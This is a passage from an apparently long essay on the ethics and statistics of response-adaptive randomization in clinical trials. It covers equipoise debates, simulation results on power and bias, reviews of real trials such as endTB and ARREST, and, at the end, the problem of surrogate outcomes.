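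London considers an objection that the statistician Leonard Savage credited to a colleague named Woodbury. If the odds are a weighted average of expert opinion, then the profession has a preference, and everyone should get the treatment it prefers. London answers that averaging opinions can produce absurd advice. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that A is better for a patient in New York and 90 percent sure that it is hot in Beijing. Another is 20 percent sure of A and 10 percent sure of the heat. Neither sees any connection between the two questions. Their average for A is 55 percent, but learning that Beijing is hot would raise it to 83 percent, and learning that it is not would lower it to 27 percent, because the weather report gives more weight to the expert who predicted it better.

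London also argues, more practically, that no doctor has to follow the average, and each already knows that equally qualified colleagues disagree. If trials ended as soon as the average favored one treatment, doctors would go on prescribing as before and their patients would be no better off. London adds that doctors who reach agreement quickly are likely to settle on a chance result.

### Where the 40 percent argument runs out

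The 2026 rejoinder sums up London's argument with an example. Suppose that 40 percent of experts favor a treatment. Those doctors may prescribe it, and their patients are then certain to get it. The rejoinder concludes that it "cannot be unethical" to give it to trial participants with some positive probability. Equipoise, despite its name, "does not require an equal distribution of anything". Expert opinion is rarely split evenly even when a trial begins, so requiring an even split would forbid most trials.

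The 40 percent may prescribe the treatment because they believe in it, while a trial assigns it at random. But objecting to adaptive trials on that ground would rule out every randomized trial, including those with even odds, so it is no reason to prefer fixed randomization.

The example is weaker over a whole trial, because the minority does not stay at 40 percent. If the seventh and eighth patients both get A and recover, the doctor who began with no opinion will be 88 percent sure that A is better, and the doctor who favored B will be 59 percent sure. If these two were the whole profession, nobody would recommend B any longer. Thompson sampling would still give the ninth patient a 12 percent chance of getting it, and London's own principle about gambles forbids that.

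A real profession has many more doctors, and some of them would hold out much longer. But patients could still be assigned to a treatment after its last reasonable supporter has given up, because the algorithm can't detect when that happens, and response-adaptive randomization as trial statisticians define it never lets the odds of an open arm reach zero. London's defense therefore requires a separate rule for closing arms, and London says that researchers can decide explicitly, as part of the trial, when a group's views no longer reflect responsible medicine. The closing rule matters more when the randomization is damped, because damping keeps the odds of the losing arm higher for longer.

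The minority view may also persist only because the doctors who hold it have not seen the data. Outside doctors usually learn nothing about a trial's results until it ends, so they can remain divided however strongly the results lean. London assumes fully informed experts. To apply that standard to real experts, researchers would have to show them the results so far and ask what they would recommend, which seldom happens. Ware's team at Harvard did this, and all four of its outside advisers favored going back to random assignment. Four advisers are a very small sample, but their answer suggests that clinical equipoise can outlast results that had already led the investigators to stop randomizing.

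Nobody has said how small a reasonable minority can be. The argument seems weaker when the minority is 4 percent than when it is 40 percent, especially if the 4 percent prescribe out of habit. London replies that every version of equipoise faces this problem and that minorities sometimes turn out to be right. Adaptive odds have an advantage over equal assignment here, because fewer patients get the treatment the minority prefers while people argue over whether that minority still counts.

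Experts may also stay divided because they are considering more than the single outcome the algorithm uses to set the odds. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Fred Gifford's distinction between asking whether a treatment produces a certain outcome more often and asking whether it is the better treatment for these patients. The second question involves side effects and quality of life as well as survival, so it may stay open even when results on the single outcome lean one way. Heynemann and colleagues think equipoise makes most sense when applied to this broader question, and they accept that people will then disagree about which outcomes matter.

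### The case for tilting the odds

If London is right, adaptive odds are permissible while clinical equipoise lasts. Their supporters go further and think that researchers who ignore a trial's results so far treat its participants worse than they need to. Critics have called Berry unethical for using Thompson's strategy in real trials, which he finds ironic because Thompson's concern was ethical from the start.

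In 2012, William Meurer, Roger Lewis and Berry argued that adaptive randomization could bring trials closer to what patients already believe about them. Many volunteers join a trial expecting it to improve their own health, even after researchers tell them it probably won't. The three propose changing the trials as well as the warnings, to give participants a better chance of receiving the superior treatment while keeping the scientific benefits of randomization.

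Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reports two other versions of the case for adaptive randomization before criticizing it. Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang point out that the last patient to enter a trial with equal odds has a 50 percent chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient treated after the trial has a much higher chance, though little has changed except that the trial has ended. Christopher Palmer argues that odds of nine to one are "a better deal for participants" than even odds. If a trial has to continue, a 76 percent chance of getting the treatment that looks better is clearly a better choice for a patient than an even chance.

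The ethical argument against keeping equal odds to the end of a trial, whatever the results show, is strong. Few trials of dangerous conditions have to do that, because a monitoring committee can recommend stopping early, as happened in the British ECMO trial. In *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) judged fixed odds with early stopping preferable to adaptive odds on both scientific and ethical grounds. Two of them had proposed the damped form of Thompson's rule eight years earlier.

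### Is it a benefit to the patient?

In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, Hey and Kimmelman (2015) argue that equal assignment is the most efficient scheme, and that adaptive odds lack the ethical advantage supporters claim for them in two-armed studies and early-phase research. With only two arms, each patient the rule moves away from the treatment that is doing worse weakens the comparison, so the trial tends to need more patients.

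Hey and Kimmelman's conclusion does not extend to later trials with several arms. London mentions such trials as the setting where adaptive odds seem to perform very well, provided the arms share a control group and outcomes appear quickly. An algorithm can then assign more patients to promising new drugs and fewer to weak ones while the control group keeps its share of patients.

Hey (2019) argues in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* that every arm in an ethical trial must be consistent with clinical equipoise. As long as that holds, Hey sees no reason to think that patients gain or lose by being assigned to one arm instead of another, so researchers should not advertise adaptive odds as an advantage to participants. The benefit is to the research system, which can resolve uncertainties with less burden on patients overall.

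Part of this argument seems to rely on the standard that Freedman rejected. Disagreement among experts guarantees that each arm is acceptable care, but not that the arms are equally likely to work. A doctor who began with no opinion and is now 76 percent sure of A has a reason to want A for a patient, even though colleagues disagree. Only theoretical equipoise would make the doctor indifferent between the arms. Hey's point about the advertising is stronger, since early results may be misleading and patients may hear "better odds" as "better treatment".

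Sim makes the most direct argument against the idea that adaptive odds serve the individual patient. Some supporters think a lean in the results is itself a reason to change the odds for the patients' sake. If so, Sim says, tilting the odds is only a partial response, because some patients still get the treatment that looks worse. Sim cites Royall, who held that once the evidence is strong enough to lower the odds of getting treatment B, the doctor's duty is to give the next patient treatment A "with certainty".

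Assigning patients to B becomes harder to justify the later they enrol, because the evidence against B is stronger and the few people still assigned to it have less reason to accept it. Patients already on B generally stay on it, even though the same evidence led the researchers to steer new patients away. Sim asks for a clear, non-arbitrary line between evidence that requires moving some patients to A and evidence that requires stopping the trial and moving all of them.

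Supporters may answer that most participants will get the better treatment. Sim replies that this justifies what happens to the few on B by what the many on A gain, which conflicts with a duty to the individual because the person on B receives none of that gain. Sim adds that an adaptive trial may need more participants for the same power, so the number of people on the worse arm can rise even while their proportion falls. Supporters who defend adaptive odds by counting people therefore have to compare how many people each design puts on the worse arm.

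Sim does not claim that all this follows under clinical equipoise, where B remains a legitimate treatment until the evidence is strong enough to convince the profession. Most of the difficulty then disappears. But Sim also asks why the odds should change at all. If unequal odds are harmless, it is not obvious why researchers should keep adjusting them.

Clinical equipoise can set the minimum that every participant is owed, and above that minimum it can still be better to have a higher chance of the treatment that looks stronger. This resolves the apparent dilemma that adaptive odds do too little if the lean matters and are unnecessary if it does not. On this view, B is good enough to give even though it is better to get A, so every new participant benefits from the tilted odds before the draw, as an individual and not only as a member of a group. Sim's objection still applies to the person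 who has drawn B. People who think the trial owed that person only a fair chance will be satisfied, but those who think the duty of care continues after the draw will not.

### What ethics committee members think

The ethics committee members who approve trials are as divided as the philosophers. Dibao-Dina, Caille and Giraudeau (2018), in *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, contacted 5,442 members around the world and analyzed 148 replies. The survey covered trials with fixed unequal odds, such as two to one, not adaptive trials. It described six trials, each with a different reason for the imbalance, and asked members to rate from 0 to 10 how ethically sound each reason was.

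The researchers used a clustering method to sort the answers into three groups. The 58 skeptics (39 percent) mostly disapproved whatever the reason. The 46 believers (31 percent) mostly approved, except when the purpose was to save money. The remaining 44 (30 percent) were circumstantial believers, who accepted safety or methodological reasons and rejected the others. The table gives the average ratings that Dibao-Dina and colleagues found.

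| Statement or reason | All | Skeptics | Believers | Circumstantial believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal odds respect equipoise | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| To gather more safety data on a treatment | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| To allow for expected dropouts | 6.0 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Methodological reasons | 5.7 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| To make patients more willing to join | 5.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
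| To save money | 3.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Because one option is a known bad deal | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Keeping people away from a worse treatment, the reason closest to the argument for adaptive odds, got the lowest rating. The comparison is imperfect because the survey described a treatment already known to be inferior or harmful, and 109 members said such a trial should not take place. In an adaptive trial, researchers only suspect that one arm is worse. Skeptics were the largest group among doctors (23 of 48). Only about a quarter of the skeptics would join a trial with unequal odds themselves, compared with about half of the other two groups.

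In their written comments, 73 members said only equal odds respect equipoise. One thought unequal odds almost by definition mean "a bias that one treatment is better than another". Another 26 said the odds need not reflect the uncertainty about which treatment is better. The 26 have the better argument for fixed ratios, since researchers can choose two to one just to collect more safety data. With adaptive odds, the 73 are right that unequal odds mean one treatment looks better, because the odds change only in response to the results. That doesn't settle whether adaptive odds breach equipoise.

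Fewer than 3 percent of members replied, so the survey cannot show how common each opinion is. Its background material also did not clearly separate the two kinds of equipoise. One definition, from the Cochrane glossary, referred to a person's uncertainty without specifying whose, and Dibao-Dina and colleagues acknowledge that some members may have answered about the wrong kind.

### Which disagreements are about words

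Some of this dispute would end if everyone used Freedman's definition of clinical equipoise. Under that definition, unequal odds of assignment do not by themselves breach equipoise, so the 73 committee members would need another objection, as would Begg if the rejoinder reports him correctly. Sim and London would also disagree much less, because Sim's welfare argument is aimed at people who think equipoise ends as soon as the data lean one way.

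Agreeing on what counts as evidence would remove a little more of the confusion. Heynemann and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicolas Fillion, who traces part of it to statistical method. In a conventional trial, the data at any point either are or are not sufficient to reject a hypothesis. In a Bayesian trial, researchers can use a trend to adjust the odds without having grounds to conclude that either treatment is superior. Two people can therefore agree about the data but mean different things when they say the evidence favors A.

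Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Royall thought that a doctor's duty to the current patient outweighs what the trial could teach, while Ware and Begg thought that future patients also have a claim. People would still have to decide how much weight to give each, and how small a minority of experts has to be before the treatment they favor becomes unacceptable.

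Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject a premise that both sides share, that investigators owe participants what doctors owe patients. They therefore consider equipoise the wrong test, and ask instead whether the trial avoids excessive risk and whether participants understand that they are in an experiment. By that standard, tilting the odds toward the leading treatment is neither especially wrong nor especially kind. Heynemann and colleagues would keep clinical equipoise for conventional two-arm trials and add other tests for newer designs. One, from Søren Holm and colleagues, is whether the "randomisation risk" is low enough for anyone to consent to. This is the risk of being assigned to an arm that researchers know or suspect is inferior.

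The participants' side of the argument also depends on how many people an adaptive rule keeps off the worse arm, and how many more it has to enrol to do so. Palmer's claim of a better deal and Sim's complaint about numbers both rest on assumptions about these quantities, which definitions and values can't settle.

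## Do more patients get the better treatment, and what does it cost in knowledge?

An adaptive rule that works as intended gives the better treatment to a larger share of the people in a trial, but a two-arm trial then usually needs more people. Sim worried that the worse arm could therefore end up with more people in total than it would without the adaptive rule.

### The price of a lopsided trial

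A trial estimates the difference between two averages, and an average based on few patients is uncertain. If outcomes vary by the same amount in both arms, the information about the difference is proportional to n × r(1 − r), where n is the number of patients and r is the share of them in one arm. The product r(1 − r) is 0.25 at 1:1, 0.22 at 2:1, 0.16 at 4:1 and 0.09 at 9:1. Matching the information from a 1:1 trial of 100 patients therefore takes about 113 patients at 2:1, 156 at 4:1 and 278 at 9:1.

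The smaller arm still shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. For the trial to yield 25 units of information, that arm must contain 25/r patients, where r is now the share on the larger arm. That is 50 patients at 1:1, 31 at 4:1 and 28 at 9:1, and it never falls below 25. So as long as the odds favour the better treatment, fewer people get the worse one, although very uneven odds reduce the number only a little further. Sim's worry applies when the odds favour the worse treatment for a while, which happens more often than one might expect.

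Suppose 40 percent of patients recover on the better treatment and 20 percent on the worse one. In the 4:1 trial, 125 patients get the better treatment and 31 get the worse one, and about 100 of the 156 do not recover. In the 1:1 trial, 70 of the 100 patients do not recover. If doctors switch to the better treatment as soon as that trial ends, about 34 of the next 56 patients do not recover either. That makes about 104 failures among the same 156 people, about four more than in the 4:1 trial.

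Doctors rarely switch that fast. If the next 56 patients all get the worse treatment while everyone waits for the results to appear, the 1:1 trial's total rises to 115. That comparison suits a disease as rare as Tay–Sachs, where few patients are outside the trial. In a common disease, patients also have to wait after the 4:1 trial ends, so the delay affects both designs equally and the length of the trial matters more. The 4:1 trial takes 56 more enrolments to finish. If one patient outside the trial gets the worse treatment as usual care for every person who enrols, 56 more outsiders miss the better treatment and about 11 more of them do not recover. That outweighs the four failures the 4:1 trial prevents among its participants. With ten outsiders for each participant, the longer trial leads to about 113 more failures outside it.

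Even four fewer failures is too generous an estimate, because nobody knows at the start of a trial which treatment to favor. An adaptive trial starts at 1:1 and shifts as results come in. If it assigned the first 60 patients equally and then switched to 4:1, it would need about 108 patients to provide the same information, and about 40 of them would get the worse treatment. It would then have only two fewer failures than the 1:1 trial with immediate adoption.

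### Korn and Freidlin against Berry

Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, made this argument with simulations in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization* (Korn and Freidlin, 2011). They compared Thall and Wathen's damped version of Thompson sampling with fixed ratios of 1:1 and 2:1 in trials of a new treatment against a control. They found that the adaptive method had "no benefits" over 1:1, which they recommended. If a better chance of getting the new treatment would attract many more volunteers, they advised a fixed 2:1 ratio instead of an adaptive one. In a letter in reply, *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization* (Yuan and Yin, 2011), Yuan and Yin agreed that the finding would greatly simplify trials if it held, then questioned what it depended on.

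In another reply, *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of four designs, adjusting the size of each until it had 80 percent power. One was a rule by Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang, which estimates the recovery rates during the trial and adjusts the allocation towards a chosen split between the arms. The first four columns of the table come from the 2026 simulations for recovery rates of 20 percent on the control and 35 percent on the new treatment, with the control count calculated from its share. The last column adds the failures to expect if every later patient, up to the 240th, gets the better treatment.

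| Design | Patients needed | On the control | Failures in the trial | Failures among the first 240 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1:1 | 219 | 110 | 159 | 173 |
| Fixed 2:1 | 240 | 80 | 168 | 168 |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 218 | 69 | 152 | 166 |
| Hu and Zhang's rule | 210 | 90 | 150 | 170 |

Zhu and colleagues stress that Hu and Zhang's rule needed nine fewer patients than 1:1 and had nine fewer failures. About six of those failures disappear only because the trial is smaller, and the people who did not enrol still need treatment. Over the same 240 patients, the rule prevents three failures. Damped Thompson sampling prevents six or seven, which is more than Korn and Freidlin's "no benefits" suggests but still under 3 percent of the patients. The fixed 2:1 ratio, which needs no algorithm, prevents about five.

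The 2:1 ratio does well here because the simulated treatment is better than the control. If it were worse, two thirds of the patients would get the worse arm, whereas an adaptive rule could shift to favor the control. In a commentary printed with the old letter, the statistician Sofía Villar lists the assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's verdict, including that the treatment is better, that the outcome is yes-or-no and quickly observed, and that the trial doesn't stop early. She also warns that the usual statistical test finds too many false differences after damped Thompson sampling, so the table may overstate how well that method performs.

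Berry's reply, an editorial in the same journal, moved the argument to trials with several arms. In *Can Bayesian Design Streamline Our Sluggish Clinical Trial System?*, he told The ASCO Post that traditional cancer trials answer a single question, while adaptive ones can test which of several treatments is best, at what dose and for which patients. He blamed resistance to adaptive odds on "Naysayers defending the status quo", but also said that some adaptive designs were "just plain dumb". Berry Consultants, the firm he co-owns, has since conceded much of the case against adaptive odds in two-arm trials. Its guide, *Response adaptive randomization*, calls two-arm trials "problematic" for adaptive odds.

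### Rules that protect power

Equal-sized arms are the most informative only if outcomes vary equally in both. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when the recovery rate is near 50 percent, so in the example with recovery rates of 40 and 20 percent, researchers learn slightly more from an extra patient on the better treatment than from one on the worse. This lowers the estimated size of the 4:1 trial from 156 patients to about 138.

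Neyman allocation, the split that gives a two-arm trial the most power, makes each arm's share of patients proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is that arm's recovery rate. When the recovery rates are 40 and 20 percent, it puts 55 percent of patients on the better treatment and yields only about 1 percent more information than a 1:1 split. When they are 90 and 70 percent, it puts 60 percent of patients on the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues point out that it puts more patients on the worse treatment whenever the two rates add up to more than 100 percent.

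An alternative that William Rosenberger and others published in 2001 minimizes the number of failures while holding power fixed. Each arm's share is proportional to the square root of its recovery rate p, so the better treatment always gets more patients. Hu and Zhang's rule in the table aimed for this split. With recovery rates of 40 and 20 percent, the split is 59:41, and the trial needs no more patients than at 1:1. Per 100 patients, nine fewer get the worse treatment and about two more recover. Adaptive odds therefore need not reduce power, but a rule that shifts them this little gives each patient only a small benefit.

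### Leaning towards the wrong arm

An average across trials doesn't show how often a trial goes badly. Robertson and colleagues simulated two-arm trials of 200 patients in which 25 percent recovered on the control and 35 percent on the new treatment. For each rule, they recorded how many more patients got the better arm than the worse one, and how often the worse arm got over 20 more patients than the better one.

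| Rule | Average lead of the better arm, in patients | Range covering 95 percent of trials | Trials with the worse arm more than 20 ahead | Average recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | −182 to 190 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson sampling, damping that fades during the trial | 50 | −28 to 122 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomized play-the-winner urn | 14 | −16 to 44 | 1.1% | 61 |
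| Hu and Zhang's rule | 17 | −10 to 46 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Everyone on the better arm | 200 | 200 | 0% | 70 |

Thompson sampling achieved half the possible gain in recoveries, but in about 1 in 40 trials it put 191 or more of the 200 patients on the worse arm. A few early failures on the better treatment make the algorithm less likely to assign it, and then so few patients receive it that its record has no chance to improve. Berry Consultants (2025) describe the same problem and advise designers not to adapt too aggressively early on.

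Any random assignment carries some of this risk. Tossing a fair coin for each patient gave the worse treatment over 20 more patients than the better one in 6.9 percent of trials. The extra risk from Thompson sampling also depends on how hard the problem is. When the better treatment's recovery rate was above about 40 percent, every adaptive rule that Robertson and colleagues tried was less likely than the coin to produce such an imbalance. With 654 patients and the original recovery rates, Thompson sampling's risk fell from 13.7 to 4.2 percent. Other simulations they cite found risks as high as 43 percent. The risk is greatest when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when a patient loses least by getting the worse one.

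In a two-arm trial, the case for adaptive odds is therefore strongest when one treatment is much better than the other and few patients will be treated outside the trial. In *Worth Adapting?*, Lee, Chen and Yin (2012) reached a similar conclusion.

### Several arms and one control

An example illustrates London's point that adaptive odds do better when several arms share a control. Suppose a trial splits 200 patients equally among four new drugs and a control, with 40 in each arm. The uncertainty in comparing one drug with the control depends on 1/40 + 1/40, or 0.05. If the algorithm instead assigns the best drug to 80 patients, the control to 60 and each of the other three drugs to 20, the sum for the best drug falls to 1/80 + 1/60, or about 0.029. A trial with equal assignment would need about 343 patients to compare that drug with the control as precisely. The adaptive trial also gives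 one of the three weaker drugs to 60 patients instead of 120.

Comparisons for the three other drugs are now less precise, with a sum of 0.067 instead of 0.05. If one of them started slowly but is really as good as the leader, the trial is now less likely to show it. Berry Consultants advise enrolling patients in the control group throughout the trial, even when early results suggest that a new treatment is better, because every estimate of benefit depends on that group.

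Simulations have given mixed results. Robertson and colleagues cite a simulation of five-arm trials in which common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal assignment to identify the superior treatments, and another by Korn and Freidlin in which a four-arm adaptive trial needed more patients. All of the unfavorable studies used versions of Thall and Wathen's rule. Rules that aim for a calculated best split raised power by two to four percentage points in three-arm trials, and some designs that protect the control had both higher power and more recoveries than equal assignment. Other simulations found Thompson-style odds more powerful than designs that keep assignment equal and drop failing arms at set points, provided that only one treatment worked. Dropping arms is simpler, and Robertson and colleagues say it is still unclear in general how adaptive odds compare with a well-chosen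 arm-dropping design.

### When patients change during the trial

Suppose treatments A and B work equally well, and recovery rates rise during the trial because supportive care improves or healthier patients start to enrol. By the halfway point, chance differences in early results have made patients more likely to be assigned to A. The table shows the expected results.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
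| First 100 patients, recovering at 30%, split 50:50 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Next 100 patients, recovering at 50%, split 80:20 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All 200 patients | 55 of 130 (42%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Arm A looks six points better, although the treatments are the same, because most of its patients arrived when recovery rates were higher. If recovery rates had fallen from 50 to 30 percent instead, arm A would have looked worse, with 38 percent recovering against 44 percent in the other arm. The false difference arises because the assignment odds and the recovery rates changed at the same time. A fixed 65:35 split would have caused no gap in either case, because both arms would have had the same mix of early and late patients.

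Analysts can remove this bias with a stratified analysis, which compares the arms within each period and then combines the comparisons. Here the difference is zero in both the first 100 patients and the next 100, so the combined estimate is zero. By the formula for information, the first period provides 100 × 0.25 = 25 units and the second provides 100 × 0.16 = 16, for a total of 41. A 1:1 trial with 200 patients provides 50, so the adaptive trial provides as much information as a 1:1 trial with 164 patients.

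Korn and Freidlin, who had raised the problem of time trends in 2011, argued in 2022 that the correction cannot avoid this loss of efficiency. According to Robertson and colleagues, Korn and Freidlin's simulations showed that stratifying can increase both the size of the trial and the chance that a patient gets the inferior treatment. The example supports the finding about the number of patients. Whether the loss matters depends on how uneven the allocation becomes, since a trial that never went beyond 2:1 would lose at most about a ninth of its information within any period.

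The size of the trend also matters. Robertson and colleagues describe simulated 100-patient trials of two identical treatments, in which the recovery rate could rise steadily in both arms. The usual test should mistakenly find a difference in 5 percent of such trials. With Thall and Wathen's rule, the error rate was about 9 percent with no trend and almost 15 percent when the recovery rate rose by 24 points. With a rule designed to favor patients' benefit more aggressively, it went from 5 percent to almost 25. With the 2001 rule that protects power, it stayed just above 5 percent throughout. The researchers who ran these simulations argued that only a change of more than 25 points should cause serious concern. That is less reassuring for an epidemic, when treatment and patients can change within weeks, or for a platform trial, which stays open for years while treatments are added and dropped.

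### Why the averages come out low

Even without a time trend, the average of an arm's results is a slightly biased estimate when those results determined how many patients got that arm. Suppose exactly half of patients recover on a treatment. One patient gets it, and a second gets it only if the first recovers. Half of the time, the first patient doesn't recover and the recorded recovery rate is 0. A quarter of the time, only the first patient recovers and the rate is 50 percent. In the remaining quarter, both recover and the rate is 100 percent. Over many repetitions, the recorded rate averages 37.5 percent instead of 50.

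Every individual result was reported correctly. After bad luck the trial stopped collecting results, so the low figure remained. After good luck it collected another result, which tended to pull the high figure back towards 50 percent. Adaptive odds have the same effect, but less drastically. For a trial that does not stop early, Robertson and colleagues show that the bias is exactly minus the covariance between an arm's number of patients and its recorded recovery rate, divided by the expected number of patients on that arm. In the example that is −0.1875/1.5, or −12.5 percentage points. The error in the difference between two arms' averages can go in either direction.

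The bias shrinks in large trials. Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026) explain in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure* that the rule decides how many patients an arm receives but not their results, so each arm's average approaches the true value as long as the arm keeps getting patients. Robertson and colleagues report that the bias tends to be small for the urn and some versions of Thompson sampling when there is no early stopping. It is larger for rules that produce arms of very unequal size, and many real trials also stop early, which adds further bias.

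A burn-in reduces the problem by making the early results more reliable before they can affect anyone's odds. Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR*, found no established guideline for its length. Too short a burn-in biases the estimates and leads the trial to report too many false differences, but if it is too long, most patients have enrolled before the odds can change. Their formula for two-arm trials accounts for the size of the trial, how quickly the rule reacts, how far its final split is likely to be from its target, and how hard the treatments are to tell apart. Success rates of 40 and 60 percent call for a longer burn-in than rates of 70 and 90 percent, because outcomes near 50 percent vary more. Their simulations suggest that burn-ins chosen this way limit the errors and keep most of the benefit to patients, although the simulations assume that each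 result arrives before the next patient does.

Analysts can also correct for the assignment rule afterwards, for example by weighting each result by the inverse of the patient's chance of getting that arm. A result from someone who had a 20 percent chance counts five times, to stand in for similar patients who went to the other arm. This method needs a record of every patient's chances. Its estimates become erratic when some chances are very small, because one person with a 2 percent chance counts as 50, and it fails if a chance reaches zero, as in the two-patient example.

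In a re-randomization test, analysts keep the patients' outcomes fixed, rerun the assignment rule thousands of times, and count how often it produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If the treatments do not differ, the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment, so the count gives a valid p-value. The test protects against unnoticed time trends, but it often considerably reduces the power to detect a real difference.

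Researchers have tested some properties of these methods more often than others. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health studies published since 2010. Among the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 calculated power and 23 of 32 calculated the rate of false positives. Only eight of 35 measured the bias of their estimates, and five of 12 checked how often their confidence intervals contained the true value. We therefore have better evidence on whether an adaptive trial can detect that one treatment is better than on whether it can accurately estimate by how much. Doctors also need that estimate to weigh the benefit against side effects.

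### How few patients can the worse arm get?

In the calculation for a 4:1 trial, the worse arm kept receiving one patient in five until the end. Kundu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that a large class of randomized rules also never stop assigning patients to the worse arm. These rules use a fixed formula to turn the current gap between the arms' averages into odds, and the formula never gives odds of zero for a finite gap. As results accumulate, the gap settles at its true value and the odds settle with it, so the worse arm keeps receiving a constant share of new patients however long the trial lasts.

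In the main example, that share is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below −Δ/c, where Δ is the true difference between the treatments and c sets how much randomness the rule keeps. If Δ equals c, the worse treatment still goes to about 159 in every 1,000 patients. Halving c reduces that to 23 in 1,000, but it also makes the odds jump more sharply after chance results. The urn also keeps giving some patients the worse treatment. With recovery rates of 40 and 20 percent, its odds settle at 57:43, so 43 percent of patients in a long trial would continue to get the worse treatment.

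If a rule always assigns the treatment with the higher average, one arm gets only a limited number of patients, however large the trial grows. But doctors can predict every assignment, and bad luck early on can make the rule abandon the better treatment. Kundu and colleagues propose reducing the randomness gradually as information builds up, with occasional forced trials of each arm. In theory, such a rule always identifies the better treatment eventually, and the share of patients on the worse one shrinks towards zero, although the number of patients on it keeps growing. Thompson sampling also eventually shifts nearly everyone to the better arm, because its probability curves narrow as results come in.

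These statements describe trials that never end, but real trials enrol hundreds of people. They still give some support to London's separate rule for closing arms.

### What trials have done

Despite all the simulations, few trials have used adaptive odds. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, searched registries and journals up to October 2023 and found 65 trials that planned to use them. The earliest was the Michigan ECMO trial, and the next four came 18 years later, in 2003. About a quarter of the 65 were in cancer, and 63 percent had more than two arms. In half of the 65, a patient's main outcome could be measured within 56 days.

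Designers have taken most of the statisticians' warnings into account. Wilson and colleagues found a burn-in in 57 of the 65 trials, typically covering a fifth of the participants, and 33 limited how far the allocation odds could move, most often by fixing the control group's share. But no trial that had finished recruiting allowed for time trends in its analysis, although REMAP-CAP, the pneumonia trial, planned to adjust for them in 13-week blocks.

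The review's abstract states that no trial put more people on ineffective arms, but this rests on only 14 of the 64 sets of results. In 47 the comparison did not apply, for example because no treatment worked, and in three it was unclear. Trials enrolled on average about 22 percent fewer people than planned. Early stopping explains much of that, but one trial enrolled 92 percent fewer because it could recruit only four people. Only 14 sets of results reported how the odds of being assigned each treatment changed over time, so for most trials outsiders can't tell how much the algorithm affected who got which treatment.

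The endTB trial, one of the larger ones, tested treatments for tuberculosis that resists the standard drug rifampin. It enrolled 754 people in seven countries and compared five new nine-month pill combinations with the usual treatment. The algorithm updated the odds of getting each treatment based on two early signs of success: whether the bacteria had disappeared from patients' sputum after eight weeks, and how patients were doing after 39 weeks. The final assessment was at 73 weeks.

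The odds of getting each treatment cannot have moved far overall. The main analysis covered 699 people in six groups of 107 to 122. The combination with the best results, at 90 percent favorable outcomes, had 115 people, while the one with the worst, at 79 percent, had 118. These counts leave out some people who were assigned a treatment, so they measure the odds only roughly. Most of the treatments worked well, and an algorithm changes the odds little when the differences between results are small. Three of the new combinations were no worse than the usual treatment in both of the trial's main analyses, and the near-equal groups made all the comparisons about equally precise.

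ARREST, at the University of Minnesota, tested ECMO, the technology used in the Michigan trial. Demetris Yannopoulos and colleagues enrolled adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not restarted after repeated shocks. They compared ECMO, started soon after arrival, with standard resuscitation. They planned to assign the first 30 patients equally between the two treatments, then update the odds of assignment after every 30 patients.

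Each group had 15 patients, but one on ECMO withdrew before the outcome was known. Six of the remaining 14 survived to leave hospital, compared with one of the 15 on standard care. With a uniform prior, Thompson's formula gives a 98.6 percent probability that ECMO was better, and undamped Thompson sampling would have given the next patient that same chance of getting it. But the trial enrolled no more patients. The result had crossed a preset stopping boundary, and in 2020 the data monitoring committee recommended ending the trial, which had assigned patients at 1:1 odds throughout.

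## What happens when the algorithm is rewarded for the wrong outcome?

The ARREST doctors counted survival to hospital discharge, an outcome that matters in itself and that they could see within weeks. Few trials have an outcome like this. The outcomes patients care about may take years to appear, so researchers often measure something quicker or easier, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumor shrinkage instead of survival. Statisticians call these substitutes surrogate outcomes. In an adaptive experiment, the reward is the outcome that researchers program the algorithm to increase. If the reward differs from what the researchers want, it is misspecified.

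In a fixed trial, a bad surrogate outcome causes harm after the trial ends, when readers conclude that a treatment works and start to prescribe it. The surrogate does not affect who gets which treatment during the trial, unless the researchers stop early because of it. In an adaptive trial, it also steers participants towards the treatment that scores well on it. The resulting unequal groups make the comparison less precise on every outcome, including the one the surrogate stands in for.

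Adaptive trials are especially likely to rely on surrogates because they need results while people are still enrolling. In a trial that enrolls people steadily for a year, the odds of getting each treatment can start to change when about 15 percent of participants have enrolled if the outcome takes eight weeks to observe, but not until more than 80 percent have enrolled if it takes ten months. For this reason, the endTB tuberculosis trial used early signs of success to update its odds.

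### A heart-drug trial as a warning

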